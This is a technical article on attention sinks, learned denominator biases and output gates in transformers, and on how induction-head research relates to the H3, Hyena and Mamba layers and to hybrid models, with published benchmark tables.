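The gpt-oss models alternate between layers where a token can attend to the whole text and layers where it can attend only to a window of 128 tokens. In a windowed layer, the first token of the text soon falls outside the window, so heads can't use it as a sink. Llama 2 collapsed under window attention for a similar reason, but a model trained with windows can adapt to them.

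Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, tested how much a learned constant helps in this situation. Its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 39 windowed layers and only 9 that attend to the whole text, which makes the key-value cache almost six times smaller for long texts. The model uses the gpt-oss formula, which the report calls a sink bias. The software first subtracts the largest score, or the bias if that is larger, from every exponent. This keeps the exponentials from overflowing and doesn't change the result, because the subtraction cancels out in the fraction.

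Before settling on this design, Xiaomi trained several versions of a smaller model with 32 billion weights on 250 billion tokens each. The table shows how three of them scored on general tests.

| Test | All layers see the whole text | 128-token windows, no sink bias | 128-token windows, sink bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 57.3 | 54.9 | 58.3 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 54.7 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
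| TriviaQA (trivia) | 53.2 | 52.8 | 53.7 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 34.2 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 9.5 | 8.9 | 10.3 |

Without the bias, windows lowered the model's score by more than two points on each of the first two tests. The windowed model with the bias did better than the full-attention model on all five tests. The bias made no difference on GSM8K.

This is the clearest published evidence that a denominator bias improves a model. But Xiaomi did not report a full-attention model with the bias, so the table can't show whether the bias fixes a problem caused by windowed attention or would help any model. Xiaomi also left the version without the bias out of its long-text and reasoning tests, and says its findings depend on its model size, data and training procedure.

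Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) extends the idea to image processing. Most layers of its image encoder use sliding windows with a sink instead of fixed, non-overlapping windows. The sliding windows let information pass between neighboring regions of the image over several layers.

### The source of the gpt-oss design

In the MIT HAN Lab blog post, Xiao writes that the gpt-oss model card "explicitly attributes" the bias to his work on StreamingLLM. The card has one sentence about the bias, which describes it as "similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks", with two references, and as a way to let a head pay no attention to any token.

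The sentence says the gpt-oss design is similar to Miller's idea and Xiao's, without saying where it came from. The gpt-oss formula is closer to Miller's. MIT HAN Lab points out that its own design is different because a learned sink token has a key that matches some queries better than others, while OpenAI's number is the same for every query. Miller's proposal can't have come from StreamingLLM, since Xiao's team used it as a comparison.

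The card shows that OpenAI's developers knew of both ideas. But it reports no comparison of models with and without the bias, so a reader can't tell whether they chose it because of what researchers had seen inside trained models or because it raised a score. The bias would also make sense to someone who knew only that softmax weights always sum to one. StreamingLLM may have contributed by showing that this flaw in the formula has large effects in real models. The evidence therefore supports a grade no higher than stated inspiration, and even that depends on a generous reading of the word "similar".

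Xiaomi's case is easier to judge because its report says that the sink bias follows gpt-oss and justifies it by benchmark scores. The report cites four studies of attention sinks but describes the theory as unsettled. Xiaomi would have had the same reason to adopt the bias even if all four studies were wrong.

### A gate on the head's output

The other kind of change doesn't touch the softmax. The head distributes its attention as usual, and the model then multiplies the result by a gate:

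gated output = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

Y is the output of the head, X is the vector of the current token, W is a learned matrix, and ⊙ is element-by-element multiplication. The sigmoid σ keeps every gate value between 0 and 1. If the gate is close to 0, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream, whatever its attention weights are.

Gates are much older than transformers, and several teams had already put one into attention. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), mostly from Alibaba's Qwen group, compared more than 30 variants to find out what the gate itself contributes. They used a dense model with 1.7 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts model, in which the feed-forward block consists of many alternative "experts" and each token passes through only a few. The second model had 15 billion weights, of which about 2.5 billion were active for any token.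 The full training set had 3.5 trillion tokens, but most comparisons used 400 billion of them.

The researchers varied where the gate sits, whether each head gets one gate value or one for each of its 128 output numbers, whether heads share a gate, and which function computes it. Gating each head's output before the final matrix worked best. Gating the queries, the keys, or the heads' combined output after that matrix barely helped. With one gate value per output number, the larger model's average perplexity fell from 6.026 to 5.761, its MMLU score rose from 58.79 to 60.82, and its GSM8K score rose from 52.92 to 55.27.

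This gate added 201 million weights, but adding weights in other ways helped less. Adding 16 more heads, which takes the same number of weights, lowered perplexity only to 5.953, and adding four experts, which takes twice as many, lowered it only to 5.964. A gate with a single value per head added just 1.6 million weights and reached 5.792. The researchers report that gating slowed the model by less than 2%.

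### Why the gate helps

Qiu and colleagues give two reasons for the improvement. The first is that a head applies two matrices in a row, one that produces the values and one that maps the output back to the residual stream. Together they are equivalent to a single matrix, which can express only a limited range of transformations because the head's vectors have only 128 numbers. A gate between the two matrices breaks this equivalence and lets the head compute more. Normalizing each head's output in the same place also breaks it, and doing so lowered perplexity to 5.847 while adding almost no weights.

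The other reason is sparsity. In the best version, the average gate value was 0.116, so the gates were nearly closed most of the time. To test whether this mattered, the researchers trained versions with restricted gates. The table shows the effects on the sinks and the massive activations.

| Gate | Perplexity | Attention on the first token | Average of each layer's largest activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
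| None | 6.026 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| One value per output number | 5.761 | 4.8% | 94 |
| One value per head | 5.792 | 7.3% | 98 |
| Shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% | 286 |
| On the values, before attention | 5.820 | 29.7% | 125 |
| Never below 0.5 | 5.900 | 45.1% | 892 |
| Same for every input | 5.917 | 36.4% | 471 |

The sink almost disappears only when each head has its own gate and the gate depends on the current token. This fits the idea that heads use sinks as a makeshift off switch. One model had a gate that couldn't go below 0.5, so it couldn't switch a head off, and that model kept nearly all of its sink.

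However, the table suggests that most of the improvement in perplexity comes from the extra computation that a gate makes possible, not from freeing the attention that the sink absorbed. The gate that never goes below 0.5 achieved almost half of the improvement, although the first token still received 45.1% of the attention. The shared gate achieved 85% of it with 30.1% still on the first token.

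The strongest practical benefits of gating may come from more stable training at high learning rates. Developers like high learning rates, which change the weights in larger steps, but they can make training unstable. In a 48-layer dense model, doubling the maximum learning rate raised the perplexity of the ordinary version from 7.421 to 9.195, while the gated version went only from 7.288 to 7.325 and improved on most benchmarks. In a longer run on a trillion tokens, the ordinary model failed to train at the higher rate, while the gated model reached 7.078, slightly better than at the lower rate. The gated models had narrower feed-forward blocks so that both versions had the same number of weights.

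Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller activations are the reason, since 16-bit training rounds very large numbers coarsely. Extra normalization, which keeps large values out of the residual stream, also let the ordinary model train at the high learning rate, but with almost no improvement over the lower rate.

The benefit can be small with settings tuned for the ordinary model. After 3.5 trillion tokens of training, the gate lowered the dense model's perplexity by less than 1%, from 6.180 to 6.130, although it removed most of the sudden jumps in the training loss.

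The gated models also handled longer texts better. The researchers trained both versions on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and at that length the gated model scored 79.77 on a long-text test called RULER and the ordinary one 79.50. They then extended the limit to 128,000 tokens with YaRN, a technique that rescales the position information without training on longer texts. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.82 and the ordinary one 31.65. The extension also lowered scores on 32,000-token texts, to 72.88 for the gated model and 37.94 for the ordinary one. The researchers have no rigorous explanation, but they suspect that the heads' sinks are tuned to the original position information and can't adjust when it changes.

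Qiu and colleagues on the Qwen team began with a design that routes tokens to different attention heads. They noticed that most of the gain remained when there was only one head and the gate just scaled its values. They then tested a wide range of gates, picked the best by perplexity and benchmarks, and used interpretability only afterwards, examining attention sinks to explain the result. By contrast, *Quantizable Transformers*, which they call the work closest to their own, had made direct use of a finding about idle heads two years earlier.

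### Sinks as implicit gates

The denominator bias and the output gate look like different remedies, but they are closely related. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show this by splitting a head's weights into the share on the sink and the rest. If the sink has a value vector close to zero, it adds nothing, and the head's output is

output = (1 − s) × (average of the other values, with weights rescaled to sum to one)

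where s is the attention on the sink. The factor 1 − s does what a gate does. A head that puts 80% of its attention on the first token behaves like a head with a gate value of 0.2. An ordinary transformer thus builds its own gates out of a token of the text.

The formula depends on the sink's value being negligible. Fu and colleagues confirmed this for several models by setting the first token's value vector to zero, which hardly reduced performance. This is further evidence against the idea that models need sinks to add a constant to a head's output.

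For a head with a learned bias b, the implicit gate can be written as

1 − s = σ(L − b), where L = log Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

L is large when at least one token matches the query well, so the gate opens when there is a good match and closes when there isn't. Qiu's gate depends only on the current token's vector, not on how well any token matched. A head with Qiu's gate can therefore output almost nothing even when a token matches strongly, which a head with a bias can't do.

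The fast attention software that most developers use doesn't support a bias in the denominator, so a model with one usually needs slower code. Fu and colleagues use the formula to avoid this. They run ordinary attention with the fast software, which also returns L, and multiply the output by σ(L − b), which gives exactly the same result as including the bias in the denominator.

They also compared the designs directly by training models with 0.6, 1 and 2 billion weights. The table shows the average score on ten tests.

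| Attention | 0.6 billion | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary softmax | 39.54 | 42.59 | 45.46 |
| Learned bias in the denominator | 40.31 | 43.27 | 46.35 |
| Gate on each head's output | 40.43 | 42.69 | 46.30 |

Both changes helped, but by less than one point each time. Fu and colleagues write that the gate did best at every size, but this was true only when they added their own new training objective. Without it, the bias was ahead in the two larger models. Differences this small give little reason to prefer either design.

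That training objective builds on the gate interpretation. Mixture-of-experts models have a known problem in which a few experts do most of the work, and Fu and colleagues found the same among attention heads. In all three designs some heads stay mostly switched off whatever the text. They therefore defined a head's importance as its average gate value, using 1 − s where there is no explicit gate, and added a penalty to the training loss:

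penalty = λ × Σ over layers of H × (standard deviation / mean of the heads' importance)²

H is the number of heads in a layer and λ is a small constant. The penalty is zero when all heads in a layer are equally active. Adding it raised the average scores by 0.15 to 1.40 points, often more than changing the attention design did. The penalty uses the finding directly, because in an ordinary transformer it makes sense only if attention on the first token means that a head is off. The largest model the researchers trained from scratch was small, but fine-tuning three existing models with 4 to 8 billion weights also gave gains.

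If a gate and a bias do a similar job, a gate should also make sliding windows workable. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) provides some indirect evidence from versions of a mixture-of-experts model with 25 billion weights. The model is built on the architecture of Qwen3.5, which uses gated attention according to Fu and colleagues. Limiting three of every four layers to a 128-token window raised the average score on nine tests from 49.87 to 51.15. If the test models kept Qwen3.5's gates, this matches Xiaomi's finding that a windowed model with a bias can beat one with full attention. But the comparison doesn't test the gates' effect, and the paper's best version, which averaged 53.81, replaced the windowed layers with linear-recurrent ones.

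### Sinks that survive

A built-in way to ignore the text does not guarantee that a model will stop using the first token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found massive activations on the first token and sinks in the middle layers of the gpt-oss models, despite the models' learned bias. The sinks appeared in only some layers. The researchers think this is because the models alternate between full and windowed layers, and a windowed head often can't reach the first token.

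They hypothesize that the sinks persist because OpenAI's bias has no value vector. A head can put attention on the bias but can't use it to add a constant to its output, so the model may keep using the first token for that. Small-model experiments by Gu and colleagues count against this hypothesis, because an extra key with a value of zero was enough to remove the sinks on the first token.

A better explanation may be that an extra key's score depends on the query, whereas OpenAI's bias is a single number that is the same for every token. A head can attend to an extra key strongly for some tokens and weakly for others. With the bias, a head that should switch off after a noun but not after a verb has to do this through its scores for the real tokens, and the first token is still the most convenient one to use. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation in a large model, which would require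 training one version with an extra key and one with a bias.

Fu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4, like the gpt-oss models, has a learned sink parameter but can still give a lot of attention to the first token. They warn that gated models could also develop sinks. An engineer who quantizes such a model or shortens its cache should therefore measure its sinks rather than assume that the design has removed them.

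Published measurements of gated attention and sinks stop at 128,000 tokens, but Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 accepts texts of a million tokens. It combines gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers with linear-recurrent layers in the other 69. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* proposes measuring the attention on the first token in those 24 gated layers at seven text lengths from 4,000 to a million tokens, with an ordinary model and a gated model without linear-recurrent layers for comparison. By the paper's preset criteria, the sink counts as fixed if the first token gets less than 5% of the attention at every length, and as not fixed if it gets more than 20% at any length.

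The paper's pilot experiment shows why the question can't be tested on small models. In models with about a million weights, adding a gate lowered the share of attention on the first token from 31.6% to 26.1%, but that share ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% across three training runs of the same ungated model. The average gate value was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in Qiu's large model, so the gates had hardly learned to close in the 1,500 training steps.

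The pilot gave a clearer result when the researchers trained the ungated model only on the final answer instead of on predicting every token. The first token's share of attention fell to 4.9%, and the model answered about as well as before. Sinks seem to form when a model has to make predictions at many positions where its heads have nothing useful to read. Language models do this throughout training, and their heads have far more tokens to ignore in a million-token text.

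The paper contains no measurements of Kimi K3 itself, and no result of the proposed test seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

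## Testing new architectures on induction and associative recall

Linear-recurrent layers, which make up most of Kimi K3, need less computation than attention on long texts. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. One head makes about 50 million comparisons on a text of 10,000 tokens and 5 billion on one of 100,000. A linear-recurrent layer does the same amount of work for every token, however long the text, and needs no key-value cache.

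A language model often has to copy names, numbers and phrases from earlier in the text. An attention head can look them up, while a linear-recurrent layer can use only what its state has kept. Between late 2022 and late 2023, researchers published three replacements for attention that need less compute, H3, Hyena and Mamba, and tested all of them on small copying tasks linked to induction heads.

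### How an induction head copies

Assume each word is one token. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and the model reads "Ada" again a page later, two heads in different layers together produce "Lovelace".

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about it. The vector for "Lovelace" now also records that "Ada" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the second "Ada" that matches any token preceded by "Ada". The key of "Lovelace" fits.
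3. The induction head copies "Lovelace" and raises its probability as the next token.

A standard model needs at least two layers for induction. A head computes its attention score only from the vectors of the two tokens it compares, and in the first layer the vector for "Lovelace" contains nothing about the preceding "Ada". Induction works for any pair of tokens, so a repeated random sequence, like the one in RazorAttention's test, is enough to reveal an induction head.

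### The evidence that induction heads matter

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The researchers measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, and followed 34 models through training.

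The difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was below 0.15 early in training. It rose to about 0.4 while the models trained on their 2.5 billionth to 5 billionth tokens, then stayed there regardless of model size. A difference of 0.4 means that perplexity is about a third lower at the 500th token than at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss had a bump. After the bump, the models were better at predicting repeated phrases but worse when a phrase changed. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, for example, they got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" until then. Models with one layer had no bump, no induction heads and little in-context learning.

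Two things that happen together need not be cause and effect, so the researchers also changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key of a token with the key of the token before it:

new key(j) = σ(α) · key(j) + (1 − σ(α)) · key(j − 1)

Here α is a number that the head learns. The key for "Lovelace" can now include "Ada" without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. In small models without feed-forward blocks, removing the induction heads also removed almost all in-context learning.

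The evidence for large models is much weaker. Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their full-size models, and they rate their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in these models as medium and correlational. In a model with 13 billion weights, they found heads that copy random sequences and also translate between languages or match abstract patterns. One such head put about 65% of its attention on the correct earlier examples in a made-up classification task. These cases make a broader role for induction heads plausible, but there are only a few of them.

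Later ablation studies support a large role for induction heads in some tasks. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) disabled a small share of these heads in Llama-3-8B and a model with 20 billion weights. Performance on abstract patterns fell by up to about 32%, to nearly the level of guessing, and the models gained little from examples in the prompt on language tasks. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) intervened during training instead. Suppressing the formation of induction heads made the model worse at in-context learning, and encouraging it made the model better. This matters because ablating a finished model shows only that it needs a head now, not that the head's formation gave it the ability, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

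Other results limit the claim. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when all induction heads were removed from three Qwen2.5 models, the two smaller ones fell to chance on synthetic sequences, but the one with 3 billion weights stayed above chance. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes in-context learning mainly to a different group, function vector heads, which pass on a compact representation of the task. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small models and found that disabling the feed-forward block in the same layer as the strongest induction head did at least as much harm as disabling the head itself.

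*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes models that learned to repeat random sequences even though their training penalized the attention pattern usually used for copying. They read the information from neighbouring positions instead. The need to copy therefore seems more stable than the mechanism, which helps anyone who wants to replace attention. Copying is a useful test for a new layer even if induction heads don't explain most in-context learning in large models, because a layer that can't copy from context will predict text badly.

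### Two small tests and the H3 layer

State-space models, the best-known linear-recurrent layers, update a state x for each input u and compute an output y from it:

x(i) = A · x(i − 1) + B · u(i)

y(i) = C · x(i)

In the versions available in 2022, the matrices A, B and C were the same for every token. An input u from k steps ago contributes C · Aᵏ · B · u to the output, so its weight depends only on the distance k. Such a layer can learn to repeat whatever came ten tokens ago, but not whatever followed "Ada", because the distance back to that token changes from text to text.

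In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) turned the induction circuit into two tests that a tiny model can learn quickly. In the induction head test, a special marker appears once in a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model must predict the token that followed it the first time. In the associative recall test, the model sees pairs of keys and values and then one key, as in "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", where the answer is 2. The induction head test is easier than a real induction head's task because the token to look for is always the same.

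The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of trained two-layer models that differ only in the layer that replaces attention. S4D and Gated State Spaces are earlier state-space layers.

| Layer | Induction head test | Associative recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

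Fu and colleagues concluded that the earlier layers lacked two abilities, remembering the token that comes after a particular event and comparing tokens in different places. They designed H3 to have both. It makes three signals from the input, named Q, K and V after the query, key and value of attention, and combines them as

output = Q ⊙ SSM₂(SSM₁(K) ⊙ V)

where ⊙ multiplies two signals token by token. SSM₁ is a state-space layer that delays its input by one token, and SSM₂ is one that can hold on to its input for the rest of the text.

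The table below shows how one H3 head, responsible for the key "a", processes the sequence "a 2 c 4 a" in a simplified version of the researchers' construction. The head's Q and K are 1 when the current token is "a" and 0 otherwise. When the current token is a number, V is that number.

| Token | Q and K | K delayed by one | V | Added to memory | Memory | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
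| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The delay does the same job as the previous-token head. The first multiplication stores a value in memory only if the token before it was "a", and the second outputs that value only when "a" appears again. Without the multiplications, the layer would add the 2 and the 4 together and couldn't separate them.

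H3 must select what to store before the key to be recalled is known, while attention keeps all earlier tokens available and selects among them later. In the researchers' construction, H3 uses one head per key, so four keys require four heads.

### H3 on real text

To see whether a layer that passes the tests also predicts ordinary text better, Fu and colleagues trained 12-layer models with about 125 million weights on 50 billion tokens of web pages.

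| Layers | Perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| S4D | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Attention | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces, with 2 attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3, with 2 attention layers | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap to attention, as the tests had suggested. But Gated State Spaces predicted text slightly better than S4D despite doing worse on both tests. And in models with two attention layers, the layer that had failed the tests was almost as good as H3, probably because the attention layers can do most of the copying, so H3 adds less.

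The researchers therefore scaled up the mixed version. With 2.7 billion weights, it had a perplexity of 5.4 on the Pile, a large public collection of texts, compared with 5.7 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. A version with 1.3 billion weights generated text up to 2.4 times faster than a similar transformer.

Without attention, H3 did badly on some language tasks. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the pure model with 125 million weights averaged 40.4 without examples in the prompt, compared with 50.8 for GPT-Neo and 53.9 for the version that mixes in attention. On one reading-comprehension test, it scored 4.6 and GPT-Neo scored 59.9. A model evidently needs to do far more than recall a value from 20 tokens to replace attention.

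### Harder tests for Hyena

Two months later, Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), three of whom had also worked on H3, published their layer in *Hyena Hierarchy*. They described their test tasks as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and made them harder by using longer sequences and more distinct tokens. They concluded from attention's success on such tasks that a layer's computation should depend on the input, that its number of weights shouldn't grow with the length of the text, and that it should be able to connect any two tokens.

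Hyena generalizes H3 by allowing any number of rounds of filtering and multiplying:

z₁ = v

zₙ₊₁(t) = xₙ(t) · (hₙ ∗ zₙ)(t)

Here v and the signals xₙ come from the input. The convolution hₙ ∗ zₙ is a sum of the earlier values of zₙ, each weighted according to how far back it is. H3 is the special case with two rounds and filters made by state-space models. In Hyena, a small feed-forward network computes each filter weight from the distance, so the filter can be as long as the text without adding parameters.

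Poli and colleagues used the recall test to help choose how to produce the filters. Of the methods they compared, a feed-forward network did best, and its lead grew with sequence length and the number of distinct tokens. They then trained two-layer models on recall in sequences of 131,000 tokens. Hyena reached 97.2% accuracy, H3 0.6%, and three other attention-free designs at most 2.3%.

A two-layer transformer scored only 32.4% at 30,000 tokens, although attention solves the short version perfectly. The low score probably reflects difficulty in training rather than a limit on what attention can do. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel et al., 2025) shows that, in a simplified model, the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length. The comparison therefore shows that Hyena learns long recall more easily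 than attention does, but not that it can recall more. The test also had few pairs to remember, because it used only 30 distinct tokens.

On the Pile, a Hyena model with 355 million weights reached a perplexity of 9.2 after 15 billion tokens, compared with 9.1 for a GPT model of the same size. Training Hyena took 18% fewer arithmetic operations. Hyena ran faster than well-optimized attention only on sequences longer than roughly 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, because graphics cards run its convolutions less efficiently. Poli and colleagues report that architectures ranked in the same order on the combined tests as on the Pile.

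### Mamba and selection

Gu and Dao (2023) write in *Mamba* that their design builds on "intuition based on important synthetic tasks such as selective copy and induction heads". Although Dao had co-led the work on H3, he and Gu disagree with the explanation behind H3 and Hyena that multiplying signals is enough to make a layer respond to content. The multiplication happens separately at each token, so it can't change how information moves from one token to the next.

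They demonstrate this with selective copying, a task in which the model must remember a few tokens scattered at random among filler tokens and reproduce them at the end. The table shows accuracy for different combinations of outer block and inner layer. S4 is a standard state-space layer.

| Outer block | Layer inside | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No gate | S4 | 18.3% |
| No gate | Selective | 97.0% |
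| H3 | S4 | 57.0% |
| H3 | Hyena | 30.1% |
| H3 | Selective | 99.7% |
| Mamba | Selective | 99.8% |

A selective layer computes B, C and a step size Δ from the current token instead of using the same values throughout. In the simplest case, the update becomes

g(t) = σ(W · x(t))

h(t) = (1 − g(t)) · h(t − 1) + g(t) · x(t)

where x is now the input, h is the state, and W is a learned matrix. If g is near 0, the layer ignores the token and keeps its state, and if g is near 1, it replaces the state with the token. A filler word can therefore pass without diluting what is already there. The gate has to be very small for this to last. With g = 0.001 on every filler token, only 37% of the stored value is left after 1,000 tokens, and keeping 99% of it over a million tokens takes a gate of about 0.00000001.

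Because the update changes from token to token, the layer can no longer use the fast convolution methods that made earlier state-space models efficient to train. Gu and Dao wrote an algorithm that keeps the large intermediate states in fast on-chip memory. In their tests, it was up to 40 times faster than a standard implementation.

Selection improved language modelling about as much as the copying test suggested. In models with about 350 million weights, replacing S4 with a selective layer inside the H3 block lowered perplexity from 10.30 to 8.95, and the full Mamba design reached 8.69. But Hyena's layer reached 10.24 in the same block, slightly better than S4, even though it scored much lower than S4 on selective copying. The test separated layers that can select from those that can't, but its scores didn't predict how the non-selective layers would rank in language modelling.

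With 2.8 billion weights, Mamba had a perplexity of 6.22 on the Pile, compared with 6.73 for Pythia, a transformer of the same size trained on the same number of tokens. Its average on several common-sense and reading tests was 63.3, compared with 59.1 for the same Pythia model and 61.7 for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. Mamba also generated text four to five times faster than a transformer of similar size. This was the largest Mamba language model in the paper, so the results don't show whether the advantage holds at greater scale.

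### A long memory of fixed size

Gu and Dao tested Mamba on induction by training two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens and evaluating them on longer ones. Mamba solved the task perfectly at lengths of up to 1,048,576 tokens, about 4,000 times the training length. No other model generalized beyond twice the training length, though the attention models ran out of memory above 16,384 tokens.

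In the test, the model has to remember which token followed a particular one and ignore the rest. The vocabulary had 16 tokens, so the answer takes only 4 bits to store, however long the sequence is. Success on longer sequences therefore shows that Mamba can hold this small memory for longer, not that it can copy unlimited amounts of text.

A fixed-size state does, however, limit how long a passage a model can repeat. If a layer's state holds 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, or 32,768 bits, it can store at most 8,192 random tokens from a vocabulary of 16, or about 2,100 from a vocabulary of 50,000. A transformer's cache grows with the text, so it has no such limit. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) cites a paper titled *Repeat after me: Transformers are better than state space models at copying*.

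Gu and Dao's account of recurrent models is compatible with this. They write that a finite state makes these models efficient, but that the models are only as good as that state's compression of the context. In their ablations, enlarging the state from 1 to 16 numbers per channel lowered perplexity from 9.73 to 8.71 while adding about 1% more weights. Later tests that query many keys in one text measure capacity more directly, and the results support keeping some attention layers.

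### Older tests and older gates

Forum writers have debated whether H3 and Mamba show that interpretability research speeds up progress in AI capabilities. The answer depends partly on how much of these designs existed before researchers first described induction heads in 2021.

Researchers who studied recurrent networks had long known that these models forget, and had built tests to measure how much. Fu and colleagues credit the associative recall test to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others on recurrent networks with a fast-changing memory. Gu and Dao trace the copying task to work on recurrent networks from the same year, and note that other researchers introduced selective copying in 2019 under the name "denoising".

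The mechanisms also have older origins. Recurrent networks have used gates to control what they keep since the LSTM of the 1990s, and Gu and Dao prove that a classical gate is a special case of their selective layer. They chose the form of Δ because of this connection. Of the parameters they made selective, Δ helped most on its own, lowering perplexity from 10.93 to 9.81. H3's arrangement of Q, K and V comes from linear attention, a 2020 approximation of attention that needs less compute. Gated State Spaces combined a state-space layer with a multiplication before H3.

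The circuit work gave engineers a reason to care when a state-space layer failed a small test like associative recall, which they might otherwise have dismissed as artificial. Olsson and colleagues gave evidence that real language models depend on this kind of copying. H3's designers cite that argument and write that studies of mechanisms "have informed the design of H3 and our selection of synthetic languages". They also sketch a two-layer attention model that solves the recall test the way an induction circuit does, and H3's delay reproduces the first step of that solution.

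H3 is therefore a strong case of stated inspiration. It is not direct use because the tests measure only a model's answers, and H3 would pass them even if induction heads turned out to be unimportant in transformers. Hyena gets the same grade because its designers used associative recall to choose its filters and name interpretability as the source of their tests.

Interpretability influenced Mamba less. Orgad and colleagues claim that induction heads directly influenced its design, but Gu and Dao name them as one of two motivating tasks. The other, selective copying, comes from research on recurrent networks and better fits what Mamba changed, because it requires a layer to skip irrelevant tokens. Induction heads are still a stated inspiration for Mamba, but its designers could have reached the same layer from recurrent gates and the copying tests alone.

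## Choosing how much attention to keep in hybrid models

H3 predicted text slightly better than a transformer once two of its twelve layers used attention, and many developers who use linear-recurrent layers have since kept some attention. Only attention layers need a key-value cache, so the number of them largely determines how much memory a hybrid model uses on long texts. With attention in one layer out of eight, the 52 GB cache from the first section's example would shrink to 6.5 GB. Developers want to keep as few attention layers as they can without weakening the model's recall of earlier text, so they need a way to measure recall.

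### Asking for many values at once

H3 and Hyena solved the short associative recall test almost perfectly, but Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, found that both still predicted ordinary text worse than transformers. To see where the errors were, they split the tokens of the Pile into two groups. The first, "recall hits", contains tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the same text, unless that pair was common in the training data. A model can often predict these correctly by looking back. The table shows perplexity for models with about 360 million weights.

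| Model | All tokens | Recall hits | Other tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |

Recall hits are only 6.4% of the tokens, but on average they accounted for 82% of the gap to attention. The researchers divide the gap on a logarithmic scale and weight each group of tokens by its size. For a smaller Hyena model, the log perplexity on recall hits was 0.84 higher than the transformer's. Multiplying by 6.4% gives 0.054, which is about the whole overall difference. The 82% is a rough figure, because the same calculation for the Hyena model in the table gives about two thirds of the gap, while the paper lists 98%.

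The older test had missed the problem because it asked for one value, at a fixed place, from a small vocabulary. Arora and colleagues therefore designed multi-query associative recall, in which the model must answer several queries in one pass, as in

a 4 b 7 c 2 b ? a ? c ?

where the answers are 7, 4 and 2. The keys recur after 4, 8 and 6 tokens. H3 and Hyena combine tokens with filters whose weights depend only on distance, so a single layer has to cover all these distances at once, while an attention head simply looks for the matching key. In two-layer models with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, attention solved the test at every length up to 512 tokens with vectors of 64 numbers. The filter-based models needed vectors with at least as many numbers as the sequence had tokens to get above 90%.

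The researchers then inserted three attention layers, about 6% of the total, into a simplified filter-based model. This lowered its perplexity from 11.01 to 8.59, below the transformer's 9.44, with 18% fewer arithmetic operations. When those layers worked only on tokens that had occurred before in the text, perplexity was 9.54. When they worked on randomly chosen tokens, it was 12.94, worse than with no attention. Recall therefore explains most of what the filter-based model lacked, but attention also helps on other tokens, since perplexity was lower when the layers worked on all of them.

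### What a fixed state can hold

Better filters can't remove the limit on how much a model with a fixed-size state can remember. *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) proves that any recurrent model that solves multi-query recall needs a state whose size in bits grows at least in proportion to the length of the input.

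Suppose a text contains 100 keys, each paired with a value drawn at random from 8,192 tokens. Each value takes 13 bits to specify. Any key could be queried later, so the model's state must store all 100 values, which takes at least 1,300 bits. For 10,000 keys, the state needs at least 130,000 bits, about four times the capacity of the 32,768-bit state in the previous section. Ordinary text is more predictable than random pairs, so a state of a given size can cover more of it.

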